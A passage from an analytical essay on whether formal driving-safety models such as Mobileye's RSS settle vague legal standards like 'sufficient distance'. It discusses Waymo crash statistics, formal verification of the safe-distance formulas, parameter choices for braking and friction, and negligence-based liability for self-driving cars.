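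Choosing the values then looks a lot like setting a speed limit. When Montana replaced "reasonable and proper" with 75 mph, nobody had to show that driving stops being reasonable at exactly 75. A limit only has to strike an acceptable balance between journey times and crashes, and drivers have to know it in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in setting the RSS parameters, between soundness and usefulness. They want regulators to choose the values, and expect them to differ on wet or icy roads and between robots and people. One value is already nearly a speed limit, since Mobileye's guide to pre-crash scenarios uses the posted limit to help determine what speed is unreasonably fast for a driver passing hidden pedestrians.

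The comparison with a speed limit works less well for a_max,brake, which is mainly an assumption about how hard the driver in front might brake, not a limit on your own driving. RSS does require the front car not to brake harder than that in a dangerous situation, but it's hard to imagine a court enforcing this against someone who braked to save a child.

### The argument against counting miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for a formal model of safety. They call attempts to guarantee safety by putting cars on the road and comparing their crashes with those of human drivers "naive at best", mainly because of the distances the cars would have to drive.

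"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" takes the human rate to be one fatal crash per million hours of driving. At an average of 30 mph, a self-driving car would need to drive at least 30 million miles to support a claim that it is as safe as a person. The paper assumes that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer, a target it bases on airbags and aviation. That target is one fatal crash per billion hours, and the paper gives the same hourly probability for a wing coming off in mid-air. Supporting a claim to meet it would take 30 billion miles of driving.

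Even these distances are too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car averaging one fatal crash per million hours has at least a 13% chance of getting through its first million hours without one. Their bound is loose, and the true figure is about 37%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the car would have to drive about three times as far, or 90 million miles. They also say that the count must start again if a programmer changes one line of the planning software.

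They also find the shortcuts inadequate. Companies can count how often a human safety driver takes over, but testing on quiet roads keeps that number low. They can drive billions of miles in a simulator, but then they have to show that the simulated people behave like real ones. Suppose a new version of the software does something odd once in a hundred million times, and it confuses human drivers into crashing. Engineers who checked the simulator against the old version would have had no reason to include that confusion. Passing a fixed list of test scenarios is also weak evidence of safety, because engineers can tune the car to those scenarios.

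RSS is meant to remove the need to test driving decisions statistically. The proof covers those decisions, so what remains is sensing errors, which engineers can test for on recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough, provided that at least two independent systems check for every object. If each system makes a dangerous mistake once in 32,000 hours, both will do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation depends heavily on the systems being independent, and anything that makes both fail at once would invalidate it.

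### What 270 million driverless miles have changed

In 2017 no company's cars had driven anywhere near these distances without a human at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles that way, about nine times the paper's 30 million and just under 1% of its 30 billion.

Sataua's Fortune article, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), reported the company's main result, that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies roughly 185 for its cars and 1,025 for people driving the same distance. That difference is too large to be due to chance. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%.

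The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, also found a large gap in its own study. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied widely by city, at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

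Mileage has shown that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do on the streets where Waymo operates, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought it couldn't practically establish. Injuries are far more common than deaths, and human drivers have an injury crash about every 260,000 miles on Waymo's comparison, so 270 million miles is enough to compare the rates.

It is harder to show that a fleet has a lower rate of fatal crashes. At the paper's rate, human drivers would have had about nine over the same distance. Even a fleet with none could claim, with 95% confidence, only that its rate was below about a third of the human rate. Showing that it was a thousandth of the human rate is still hopeless. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total through March at just over 220 million miles, so the company added about 50 million in three months. At that pace it would take roughly 150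 years to reach the 30 billion miles needed, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

Perhaps nobody needs to show that. The thousandfold target was a guess about what the public would tolerate, and Sataua reports that people already take more than half a million Waymo rides a week. For now the target looks too strict, though one terrible crash could change people's minds.

A good record also applies only to the kind of driving that produced it. Quartz notes that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped, and an earlier version of Waymo's safety page compares them with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways. In November 2026 California barred the cars from its freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company said nobody was hurt. RSS wouldn't have kept the cars out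 of the closure either, because it regulates distances between road users and has no rule about closed lanes.

The objection about software changes is also partly right, because Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. The total can't rule out a fault introduced by a recent update, though restarting the count after every update would be excessive, since each new version shares most of its code with the last. Waymo calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and decides whether its cars are ready using a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

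A better argument for Mobileye than the one about distances is that RSS addresses who behaved properly, while Waymo's figures include crashes that other people caused. If a court had to decide whether a particular car was following too closely at a given moment, RSS would give it an answer, but an 82% reduction across five cities would not help.

### What the proofs certify

That answer depends on the mathematics behind it being correct, and several groups have checked parts of that mathematics more strictly than the original paper did. Strauss and Mitsch modeled driving in KeYmaera X as a loop. If the gap is safe, each car may choose any acceleration within its limits; otherwise, both must respond properly. The cars then move for a while according to the equations of motion, and the loop repeats.

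The proof that no trip round the loop ends in a collision relies on a condition that is true at the start and stays true through every trip. The condition is that if both cars braked now, the rear car at a_min,brake and the front car at a_max,brake, the rear car would still stop behind the front one.

Strauss and Mitsch had to list their assumptions because a proof checker doesn't accept unstated ones. One is that a_min,brake is smaller than a_max,brake. In the original paper, this condition appears only in the middle of a proof. A page or so later, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest raising a_min,brake for self-driving cars because such cars brake better than people. If it is raised past a_max,brake, the proof no longer applies. Koopman and colleagues corrected this case.

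The computer-checked version also simplifies real driving by leaving out tyre friction and letting cars change their acceleration instantly. When two cars approach each other, it uses the same braking rate for both, whereas the original lets the car on the correct side of the road brake more gently.

Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, developed a logic for proving that a system in which a simple monitor takes over from a complicated driving program is safe, even if nobody can inspect the main program. They tried it on a car that has to cross two lanes and stop on the hard shoulder. One set of rules guarantees that the car gets there without a collision, but only if the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, the car falls back on ordinary RSS, which still prevents a collision but may leave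 it short of the shoulder. Eberhart and colleagues write that controllers backed by logical proofs "never go wrong", but their own system needs a fallback because the assumptions behind a proof can fail.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) uses Event-B, a method in which engineers start with a very rough model and add detail in stages, proving at each stage that they haven't broken anything. The paper points out that earlier work on this manoeuvre had derived safe manoeuvres for the backup program but hadn't proved that the switch to it happens in time. A rule that the backup takes over when the safety condition is "about to" fail can't be programmed until someone specifies how soon that is.

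Kobayashi and colleagues learned from their attempt at a proof that the backup must take over if two more control cycles at full acceleration could break the condition. For example, a car that is travelling at 10 m/s towards its stopping place and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s² and each cycle lasts a second, the backup must take over with 48.5 m to go. With cycles of a tenth of a second, 15.6 m is enough.

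Their model also assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed, and its formula for following distance omits response time. With the example values used earlier, the formula gives 39 m at 25 m/s instead of 50 m.

Under the theorem for one car following another, the rear car doesn't hit the front car if the gap is safe at the start, neither car reverses, both always respond properly, and a_min,brake is smaller than a_max,brake.

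"Safe" in the theorem means only that the gap is at least d_min, so the proof also holds for unreasonable parameter values. If a_max,brake is 5 m/s² and a_min,brake is 4.9 m/s², with the other values as before, the safe distance at 90 km/h is 12 m, or half a second of travel. A traffic police officer might consider that gap too short, but KeYmaera X would still verify the proof.

### Traffic flow and the 99% estimate

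Mobileye makes its most ambitious claim about usefulness in *Vision Zero*, which proposes adding RSS to human-driven cars. The title refers to the Swedish policy of eliminating deaths and serious injuries on the road. *Vision Zero* criticizes the usual methods for slowing everybody down. For example, cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h makes journeys take about two-thirds longer.

Many cars already have automatic emergency braking. According to the paper, this and collision warnings together reduce front-to-rear injury crashes by 64%. The brakes come on when the *time to collision*, the gap divided by the difference in speed, falls below about two seconds. A car doing 10 m/s behind one doing 9.99 m/s therefore won't brake until the bumpers are 2 cm apart.

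The proposed system would start braking gently as soon as the gap became shorter than the RSS safe distance, then gradually brake harder. A false alarm would then be a minor nuisance rather than a fright, so engineers could make the system more sensitive and use it at motorway speeds. Drivers who disliked it could turn it off.

*Vision Zero* estimates that this would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes without reducing the flow of traffic. The paper gives little support for either part of the claim. Its 99% figure for crashes in general comes from assuming that the system fails in one out of 100 dangerous situations, which is close to assuming the answer. The paper includes no simulation or traffic data.

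Whether traffic would keep flowing depends on the parameters. At 25 m/s, a lane of 5 m cars with 1.5-second gaps carries about 2,100 cars an hour. With the 50 m gaps from the worked example, it carries about 1,600. Raising a_min,brake from 4 to 6 m/s² doubles that to 3,200. RSS can therefore be useful, but only if someone chooses suitable parameter values.

### Does it agree with human judgement?

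Soundness matters most to the claim that RSS settles what the norm requires, but it has been tested the least. Mobileye's main evidence for it is a guide to the US road safety agency's pre-crash scenarios. The guide's stated aim is to show that whenever a driver's response counts as proper under RSS, a person would also judge it proper.

The guide supplies both sides of that comparison. It applies the rules to each type of crash and then gives the common-sense conclusion, without a survey of drivers or a review of how courts had decided similar cases. This hardly matters for a driver who runs into the car ahead, because nearly everyone would agree. It matters more in what the guide calls the "grey area", where people don't have a clear view for RSS to match.

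One of the guide's examples counts against Mobileye's promise that RSS will never clear a self-driving car of blame when people would blame it. Suppose a self-driving car without priority pulls out of a side road when a car on the main road is 120 m away and travelling at 25 m/s. With a one-second response time, the driver on the main road needs 117 m to stop, so RSS allows the self-driving car to pull out. If the other driver is looking at a phone and hits the self-driving car, under RSS that driver is solely responsible.

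Mobileye defends such results by saying that they make a self-driving car more careful, but this defence applies only when that car is on the main road. Here the self-driving car came from the side road, and it is not at fault under RSS.

Mobileye has invited outsiders to look for situations that RSS can't handle. RSS handles this one without difficulty, but many people would disagree with the result. A regulator could make such crashes rarer by requiring more room before anyone pulls out. When one did happen, though, only the driver who had room to stop would still be at fault under RSS. Changing the parameter values can't resolve the disagreement, because it is about the rule itself.

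## The view that the vagueness has only moved

A sceptic can accept every proof about RSS and still think it leaves open whether a gap is sufficient, which drivers used to judge for themselves. To calculate the gap, the people who program the car must first decide how hard the driver in front might reasonably brake, and "reasonably" is no clearer there than it was in Lord Atkin's judgment. On this view, the formulas have moved the vagueness from the gap to the assumptions used to calculate it.

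### Where the vague words reappear

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters to "some reasonable values". Physics doesn't determine a_max,brake, the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. Koopman and colleagues point out that most vehicles aren't designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but owners fit better brakes and grippier tyres, and some drivers have stronger legs. Somebody has to decide which of these cars a careful driver may ignore. With the other values from the worked example, raising a_max,brake from 7 to 9 m/s² increases the safe distance at 90 km/h from 45 m to 55 m.

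The rear car's braking rate has a similar problem. Hasuo reads a_min,brake as the hardest *comfortable* braking, and "comfortable" is another vague word. Koopman and colleagues read it as the least the car's brakes can manage, which is a fact about the car. The formula is the same, but the two readings can give very different distances.

Vagueness also returns in the treatment of hidden road users. RSS lets drivers disregard "unreasonable" situations, but its definition of these becomes exact only after someone sets a limit on how fast an unseen child might emerge. If the limit is stricter near a school, someone must also decide how close counts as "near" and whether the stricter limit applies on Sundays.

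At junctions and crossings, the formulas can be applied only once it is settled who has priority. Signs and lights usually settle this, but not always. RSS gives pedestrians priority on residential streets and cars priority on fast roads with a pavement, but many roads have houses along them and also carry fast through traffic. Setting the response time and braking rate doesn't determine which rule applies to such a road. If pedestrians have priority there, a car approaching someone who is jogging towards the kerb must be able to stay about 5 m clear, whereas if cars have priority, the driver may assume that the jogger will stop.

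Even the term "lane" can cause trouble, as Botham and Ellims (2020) show in *Issues with Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* by asking what a lane is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by discussing the roundabout around the Arc de Triomphe, which has no well-defined lanes. They apply the rules there to the routes that cars follow. When a car can't tell which route another driver is taking, it has to allow for every route the driver might be taking.

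### Principles that stay in English

Hasuo places two requirements on every RSS rule. First, a car that obeys the rule must not collide with anything, which mathematicians can prove. Second, the car must follow the five common-sense principles.

Hasuo argues for the second requirement in the simplest case, where one car follows another. The principles "Don't hit the car in front" and "avoid a crash if you can" hold because there is no collision. The other three principles concern cutting in, right of way and poor visibility, none of which arises on a single lane. The argument is convincing, but Hasuo says it is not a "theorem" in a rigorous sense, because nobody has formally defined the principles.

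A proof can show that cars obeying a formula don't collide, but only an informal argument connects the formula with "don't cut in recklessly". This gap matters most in court, where someone could argue, without contradicting any theorem, that a driver cut in recklessly despite leaving the full safe distance. Hasuo still values these informal arguments for explaining RSS to the public and deciding liability. He would also like finer versions of the principles that account for different countries and driving cultures, and for signals between drivers, since a flashing indicator changes other people's duties.

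The proofs also rely on an exception that none of the five principles mentions. Hasuo excludes the case of a comet stopping the front car dead because nobody would hold the driver behind responsible, just as nobody would if a third car had cut in recklessly. Lawyers call such an event an act of God. Koopman and colleagues list less exotic examples, including a boulder falling onto the road, a sudden freeze and a spilled cargo of slime eels. A driver behind a lorry with a badly tied load might have less of an excuse. The exception is a case of open texture more than vagueness, because nobody can list all such events in advance.

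RSS gives "responsible" a technical meaning that can differ from the ordinary one. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle's departure from the proper response turns out to help other people.

### The crash that the original formula misses

Koopman and colleagues examined what happens to the safe distance on real roads, as part of a joint project to validate and improve RSS. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the research and employed one of the three authors, Jack Weast. If anything, this makes the paper's criticisms more credible, but it is also a reason to examine the remedy closely.

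Their first finding, which is unrelated to vagueness, concerns the collision that can happen partway through braking when the rear car has better brakes. Suppose the rear car in the worked example brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², and the response time is 1 s. From 25 m/s, the rear car stops in 71.6 m and the front car in 78.1 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car speeds up for a second while the front car is already slowing down, so at that distance it would hit the front car before either stopped.

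Koopman and colleagues keep the original distance, which they call d′, and add a calculation for the moment when the cars are closest. During the response time, the gap shrinks by

d″ = (v_r − v_f) ρ + ½ (a_max,accel + a_max,brake) ρ²

At the end of that time, the rear car is faster than the front car by

Δv = (v_r − v_f) + (a_max,accel + a_max,brake) ρ

The gap keeps shrinking until the speeds match, which takes Δv / (a_min,brake − a_max,brake) seconds. The paper's expression for the further shrinkage simplifies to

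d‴ = Δv² / (2 (a_min,brake − a_max,brake))

The corrected safe distance is then

d_min = max { d′, d″ + d‴ }

The correction applies when the rear car has better brakes and is moving faster than the front car at the end of the response time. Otherwise, the original formula applies. In the example, the gap shrinks by 3 m during the response time and 4.5 m afterwards, so the rear car needs a gap of 7.5 m. The correction matters for self-driving cars, which may well have better brakes than the cars they follow.

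### Friction, slopes and bends

The rest of the paper is about how anyone could know the right values. A car can brake only as hard as its tyres grip, and grip is the friction coefficient μ multiplied by the force pressing the car onto the road. On a level road, this limits braking to μ × 9.8 m/s². Some tyre materials have a μ above 1, so no one can rigorously prove a maximum for the front car's braking without restricting which tyres people fit.

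On a downhill slope of angle θ, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity works against the brakes, so the braking limit becomes 9.8 × (μ cos θ − sin θ) m/s². With a μ of 0.8, which is normal for a dry road, a 10% gradient reduces the limit from 7.8 to 6.8 m/s². With a μ of 0.1, which is plausible for ice, the same gradient reduces it from about 1 m/s² to zero, so the car cannot slow down.

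Bends use up grip as well, because the tyres have to turn the car while slowing it down. On a level bend with a radius of 100 m, a car doing 25 m/s needs 6.25 m/s² of its 7.8 m/s² to stay on the road. The two forces act at right angles, so this leaves 4.7 m/s² for braking. Banking can add or remove grip, depending on which way the road tilts.

A car's own braking ability is also uncertain, since brakes fade when hot and work less well after the car drives through a puddle. Braking depends on the surface under each tyre, so average road conditions aren't much help. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

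Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and a maximum acceleration of 0.3 g. These are some of their results, in metres:

| Front car's hardest braking | Rear car brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | 0.3–0.4 g | 0.6–1.0 g | 1 g or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.6–0.7 g | 681.7 | 86.4 | 26.9 | 5.3 |
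| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| 1 g or more | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

Each figure covers the worst case within its ranges. The shortest distance, 1.4 m, comes from the corrected formula, and the original would have given zero. The longest, 727 m, assumes that the rear car is on ice and that the front car's braking has no limit, so the front car stops instantly. Limiting the front car's braking to 1 g only reduces the distance to 695 m, because the rear car's slide accounts for nearly all of it.

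The choice of a_max,brake makes much more difference on a good road. A rear car that can brake at 0.6 g needs a gap of 27 m if the front car brakes at up to 0.7 g, 41 m if the limit is 1 g, and 72 m if there is no limit. Surveys of cars' brakes could show how many exceed 1 g, but not whether a careful driver has to allow for those few.

### Dividing the road into small regions

A car that always allowed for the worst case would leave a gap of more than 700 m even on a dry road in July. That gap might still be too short. Koopman and colleagues imagine a steep, icy valley where the front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back and hits the car following it.

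They propose dividing the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which engineers intend a car to drive itself, into many small regions, or micro-ODDs. One might cover driving at 54 to 56 mph on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway, and another might cover icy hills. Each region has fixed bounds on the parameters, so engineers can prove that the car is safe in the worst case within those bounds and then try that case on a test track. The car changes region as conditions change. If it is outside all the planned regions, it moves to a defensive one, which usually means stopping.

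To choose a region, the car estimates how likely various conditions are. The chance that a child will run into the road is low in the middle of the night and medium when children are nearby. When a ball rolls out, the chance is high and the car must go extremely slowly. In near-freezing weather, a car approaching a bridge should switch to a region that allows for ice, even if it hasn't detected any. A company could start with cars that go no faster than 20 km/h in most conditions and add faster regions as engineers prove them safe. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching regions to future work.

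They anticipate the objection that this is "just shuffling uncertainty around" and reply that it puts the uncertainty in a more manageable form. Engineers don't need to put probabilities into the safe-distance formula, so the proof for each region remains exact. The uncertainty is then about whether the car has chosen the right region, which it may fail to do because of faulty measurements or predictions.

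That is a good answer about uncertainty, but it doesn't deal with vagueness. Suppose a car estimates a 1 in 500 chance of ice around the next bend. It needs a gap of 41 m if it assumes a dry road and 695 m if it assumes ice. (It could also slow down, but then someone has to decide by how much.) It is surely careless to ignore a 1 in 10 chance of ice and excessive to allow for a 1 in a billion chance, so somebody has to pick a threshold in between. The proofs don't determine that threshold. It depends on what a careful driver would do, which is what the formulas were supposed to specify.

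### Other formulas for the same rule

If physics alone determined the RSS formula for "safe distance", others who formalized the same rule should have arrived at a similar formula. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich began formalizing it two years before RSS appeared.

Rizaldi and Althoff (2015), in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, translated several of the Vienna Convention's rules for motorways into Isabelle/HOL, a system for writing and checking proofs. The treaty doesn't specify a safe distance, so they had to supply one. They counted a gap as safe if the rear car would stop behind the front car when both braked equally hard at the same moment. For two cars at the same speed, any gap passes this test, even a centimetre. They acknowledge leaving out reaction time for simplicity. As a rule for human drivers, their definition isn't an admissible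 precisification in Fine's sense, because a centimetre at motorway speed is clearly unsafe.

The group's later versions are more serious rivals. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, allowed the cars to have different brakes but kept the reaction time at zero, since a self-driving car reacts almost instantly. They also covered collisions that happen partway through braking, three years before Koopman and colleagues corrected RSS for them. The two solutions are the same when the reaction time is zero.

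*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) added a reaction time during which the rear car holds its speed. It separates *codifying* a rule (writing out its logical structure) from *concretising* it (defining terms such as "safe distance"), so a rule can be fully codified and still be as vague as before.

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) draws on German law and court decisions as well as the treaty, and lists its numbers as "user-defined parameters". The next table applies each version to two vehicles travelling at 25 m/s, using values from the papers.

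| Version | Response time | Braking, rear and front (m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and Althoff | None | Equal | Anything above 0 |
| Rizaldi and colleagues, 2016, lorry behind a car | None | 6.9 and 7.8 | 6 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 s | 10 and 10.5 | 9 m |
| Rizaldi and colleagues, 2017 | 1 s | 8 and 8 | 25 m |
| RSS, worked example | 0.3 s | 4 and 8 | 50 m |

The comparison partly supports both sides. Most of the spread comes from the parameter values, as Mobileye would expect. With the response time and braking rates from the RSS example, the 2017 formula gives 47 m and RSS gives 50 m, because RSS lets the rear car accelerate before it brakes. People who formalize the rule carefully seem to end up comparing stopping distances.

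But some differences are in the rules themselves. Maierhofer and colleagues give a driver three seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in. RSS has no fixed grace period, so the three seconds don't correspond to any of its parameters. Both rules are sensible readings of the law, and a regulator would have to choose between them before choosing any values.

The Munich rule is still in use. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to driving decisions proposed by a large language model. The paper considers putting the traffic rules in the model's instructions, but raises the concern that the model would interpret them ambiguously.

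### Removed, moved or made smaller

Arguments about RSS often conflate three compatible claims: that it removes vagueness by stipulation, that it moves vagueness to the choice of numbers, and that it makes the remaining disagreement smaller and measurable.

RSS does remove vagueness from its own term, "safe distance". Once someone has set the parameter values, any gap is either at least d_min or shorter, with no borderline cases. But Article 13 still says "sufficient distance", and those words keep their ordinary meaning unless a legislature or a court adopts the RSS definition. Until then, a judge could find that a driver had kept the RSS safe distance but that it wasn't sufficient.

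The claim that vagueness moves to the numbers is right about a_max,brake and the limits on hidden road users. It is too narrow, because neither priority on a mixed street nor the exception for comets is a number. It also overstates the vagueness of some numbers, such as the response time of a particular car's computer, which engineers can measure.

Better measurements can settle uncertainty about physical facts, but not vagueness. In 2016 Rizaldi and colleagues checked 3.9 million readings from US Highway 101 and found that 99.74% met their definition of a safe distance. As they allowed for increasing measurement error, the share they could confirm as safe fell to 99.05%, then 97.48%, then 90.92%. The definition remained just as sharp, so each unconfirmed gap either met it or didn't, and better instruments would have shown which. None of these gaps was a borderline case.

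Most of the problems that Koopman and colleagues describe, such as worn brakes and unseen ice, come from not knowing how hard a car can brake, so the icy valley does not show that RSS is still vague. The choice between planning for braking at 0.7 g or 1 g is better evidence, because it remains even when everybody knows how hard cars can brake.

The disagreement has certainly become measurable. If one regulator sets a_max,brake at 7 m/s² and another sets it at 9 m/s², their safe distances at 90 km/h differ by 10 m, and both can see why. They can also see which disagreements have little effect. With a response time of 0.3 s, assuming that the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² rather than not at all changes the distance by less than 4 m.

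The formula helps people find the assumption they disagree about, but it probably hasn't made the disagreement smaller. The driving instructor's advice allows a gap of 50 to 75 m at 90 km/h, while plausible changes to the worked example gave gaps from 23 to 78 m.

### No sharp edge around the reasonable values

The sorites series can be repeated with braking rates in place of gaps. Suppose a regulator accepts 8 m/s² as a reasonable value for a_max,brake. Then 7.99 m/s² must be reasonable too, since at 90 km/h the change shortens the safe distance by only 5 cm. After 399 such steps, the value is 4.01 m/s² and the safe distance is less than 12 m, or about half a second of travel, which is too short for most people.

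The vagueness that remains is higher-order, because "reasonable value" for a parameter has borderline cases of its own. Ruling that anything from 6 to 10 m/s² is acceptable doesn't remove it, because someone can ask why 5.99 isn't.

One response is to leave the doubtful cases undecided. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) does this for the German rule on following distance. The paper finds that stopping distance depends on too many things, including road surface, tyres and weather, to be defined completely. The rule also contains the word "generally", which allows exceptions such as moving off after waiting in traffic. The paper therefore uses one test for clear compliance and another for clear violation, and gives no verdict on cases that meet neither. This handles borderline cases better than a single line does,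 but each test still has a sharp boundary, and a critic can ask why clear compliance ends exactly there. Adding another doubtful band around each boundary would create more boundaries open to the same objection.

The best reply for defenders of RSS is that a regulator only needs to choose a value well inside the reasonable range, which it can do without knowing exactly where the range ends. For example, it can choose 8 m/s² without deciding whether 5.99 m/s² is reasonable.

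A shared number can also prevent crashes that vagueness causes. Hasuo compares the RSS principles to contracts, which each driver keeps and relies on others to keep. Suppose the driver in front thinks it reasonable to brake at up to 8 m/s², while the driver behind thinks it reasonable to plan for 6 m/s². With the other values from the worked example, the rear car follows at 37 m when it needs 50 m, and in the worst case it hits the front car. Both drivers may have been reasonable, but they crashed because they interpreted "reasonable" differently. A published figure would have prevented the crash even if it was slightly arbitrary.

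Hasuo also says that a proved rule stays proved, so the set of proved rules can only grow. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* added one for intersections and found it safe and not overly cautious in experiments.

This reply works well for a_max,brake, where one decision can cover millions of cars. It is harder to apply to the jogger on the mixed street. A city could provide the input for the formulas by labeling every road on a map as giving priority to pedestrians or to cars. But officials would have to choose street by street, and on many streets people would have good reasons to disagree with the choice.

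## The view that the standard should stay vague and be judged case by case

A legislature could leave "reasonable care" as vague as it is now and apply it to software, without classifying the jogger's street. If a self-driving car then hit the jogger, a court would ask whether a reasonable driver would have slowed down for that jogger on that street at that hour.

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) explain how this could work in the United States. Widen is a law professor. Koopman is one of the three researchers who corrected the RSS formula for safe distance, so he doesn't oppose formulas in general. They propose a new legal category, the "computer driver", and would make the manufacturer liable for the computer driver's negligence.

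### What an injured person would have to show

An ordinary negligence claim has four parts, which are duty, breach, causation and damages (Greenberg Traurig law firm, *Self-Driving Vehicles*). Koopman asked the US Congress to settle the first by giving a computer driver the same duty of care as a human driver in any situation (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). The injured person would still have to prove that the car drove in a way that would be negligent in a human, that this caused the crash and that she suffered a loss.

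Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps in a reclining seat. US courts would normally find a human driver negligent for this, because breaking a traffic law without an excuse is enough to establish negligence. If the same rule applied to a computer driver, the pedestrian's family would mainly have to show that the light was red. Otherwise, they might have to prove that the car was a defective product, which is slower and more expensive. Koopman would keep product claims as a last resort.

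The word "negligence" fits software awkwardly because, as *Mind the Gaps* (2025) points out, it means carelessness or inattention, which only a human mind can have. Widen and Koopman's computer driver is openly a legal fiction, and a court would judge only how the car behaved, not whether the software was paying attention.

A judge or jury would decide after the crash, and could divide the blame. In the earlier example, a self-driving car pulls out 120 m ahead of a driver who is looking at a phone. RSS holds only the distracted driver responsible, but a jury might think a reasonable driver would have waited, and make the manufacturer pay a share. Koopman and Widen expect a computer driver to allow for other people's foreseeable rule-breaking, such as speeding or going straight from a turning lane.

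The benchmark is a "reasonable driver", which Koopman (2023) distinguishes from an average driver in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*. A good overall record is no defence. As Koopman and Widen put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Koopman accepts that judging robotaxis one incident at a time may not be the best way to reduce total harm, but he thinks the public will insist on it.

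No US legislature had adopted the proposal by May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig, some courts had imposed strict liability instead, which makes a manufacturer pay even if nobody can show that the car drove carelessly.

### Slowing down before there is anything to see

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off, causing a minor injury. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and the child ran out from behind one of the vehicles. By Waymo's estimate, the impact would probably have been faster with a person at the wheel.

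Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that this comparison starts too late. Waymo's model estimates how an alert human driver in the car's place would have reacted once the child was visible. It doesn't account for whether that driver would already have been going more slowly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a child comes into view 8 m ahead of a car that is doing 40 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s². A computer that reacts in 0.3 s hits the child at 25 km/h. A human driver who takes a full second to react would travel 11 m before braking, and so hits the child at 40 km/h. But a human driver who had slowed to 15 km/h because of the school traffic would have stopped in just over 5 m, even with the slower reaction.

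RSS is less open to this objection than Waymo's model, because its limits on hidden pedestrians affect a car's speed before anyone appears, and engineers can make them stricter near a school. But the engineers have to anticipate the reasons for extra caution. A map and a clock can show that a car is near a school at drop-off time, but someone also has to decide how much a crossing guard or a row of double-parked cars should count. A jury can consider all of these, as well as reasons nobody listed. The US road safety agency has taken a similar approach by opening an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution".

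### How a rule without a number can guide a driver

Montana's Supreme Court struck down "reasonable and proper" as a speed limit because drivers couldn't tell what it required. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is more favourable to such rules in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011), where he argues that a law can guide people by getting them to think about their situation, as well as by telling them exactly what to do. To obey a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed near a school, a driver has to watch the road, as she should, whereas she could obey a 40 km/h limit by checking her speedometer.

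Timothy Endicott, another legal philosopher, argues in *The Value of Vagueness* (2011) that precision has its own drawback, because a sharp line treats some cases in a way that the law's purpose doesn't support. Whether that is worse than uncertainty depends on the subject. For example, a legislature could forbid parents to leave any child under 12 alone for more than 20 minutes, but this rule would apply to a sensible 11-year-old doing homework and not to a toddler left beside a pond for ten minutes. A vaguer ban on child neglect fits both cases better.

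The US Supreme Court once tried a precise rule for drivers at railway crossings. In 1927 it held that a driver who can't otherwise be sure whether a train is near "must stop and get out of his vehicle" (quoted in Rachlinski 2022, *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*). The Court abandoned the rule seven years later in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*. Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out can be useless or even dangerous, since a train that was out of sight when the driver looked may arrive while he is walking back to his truck. The Court went back to asking what was reasonable at the particular crossing.

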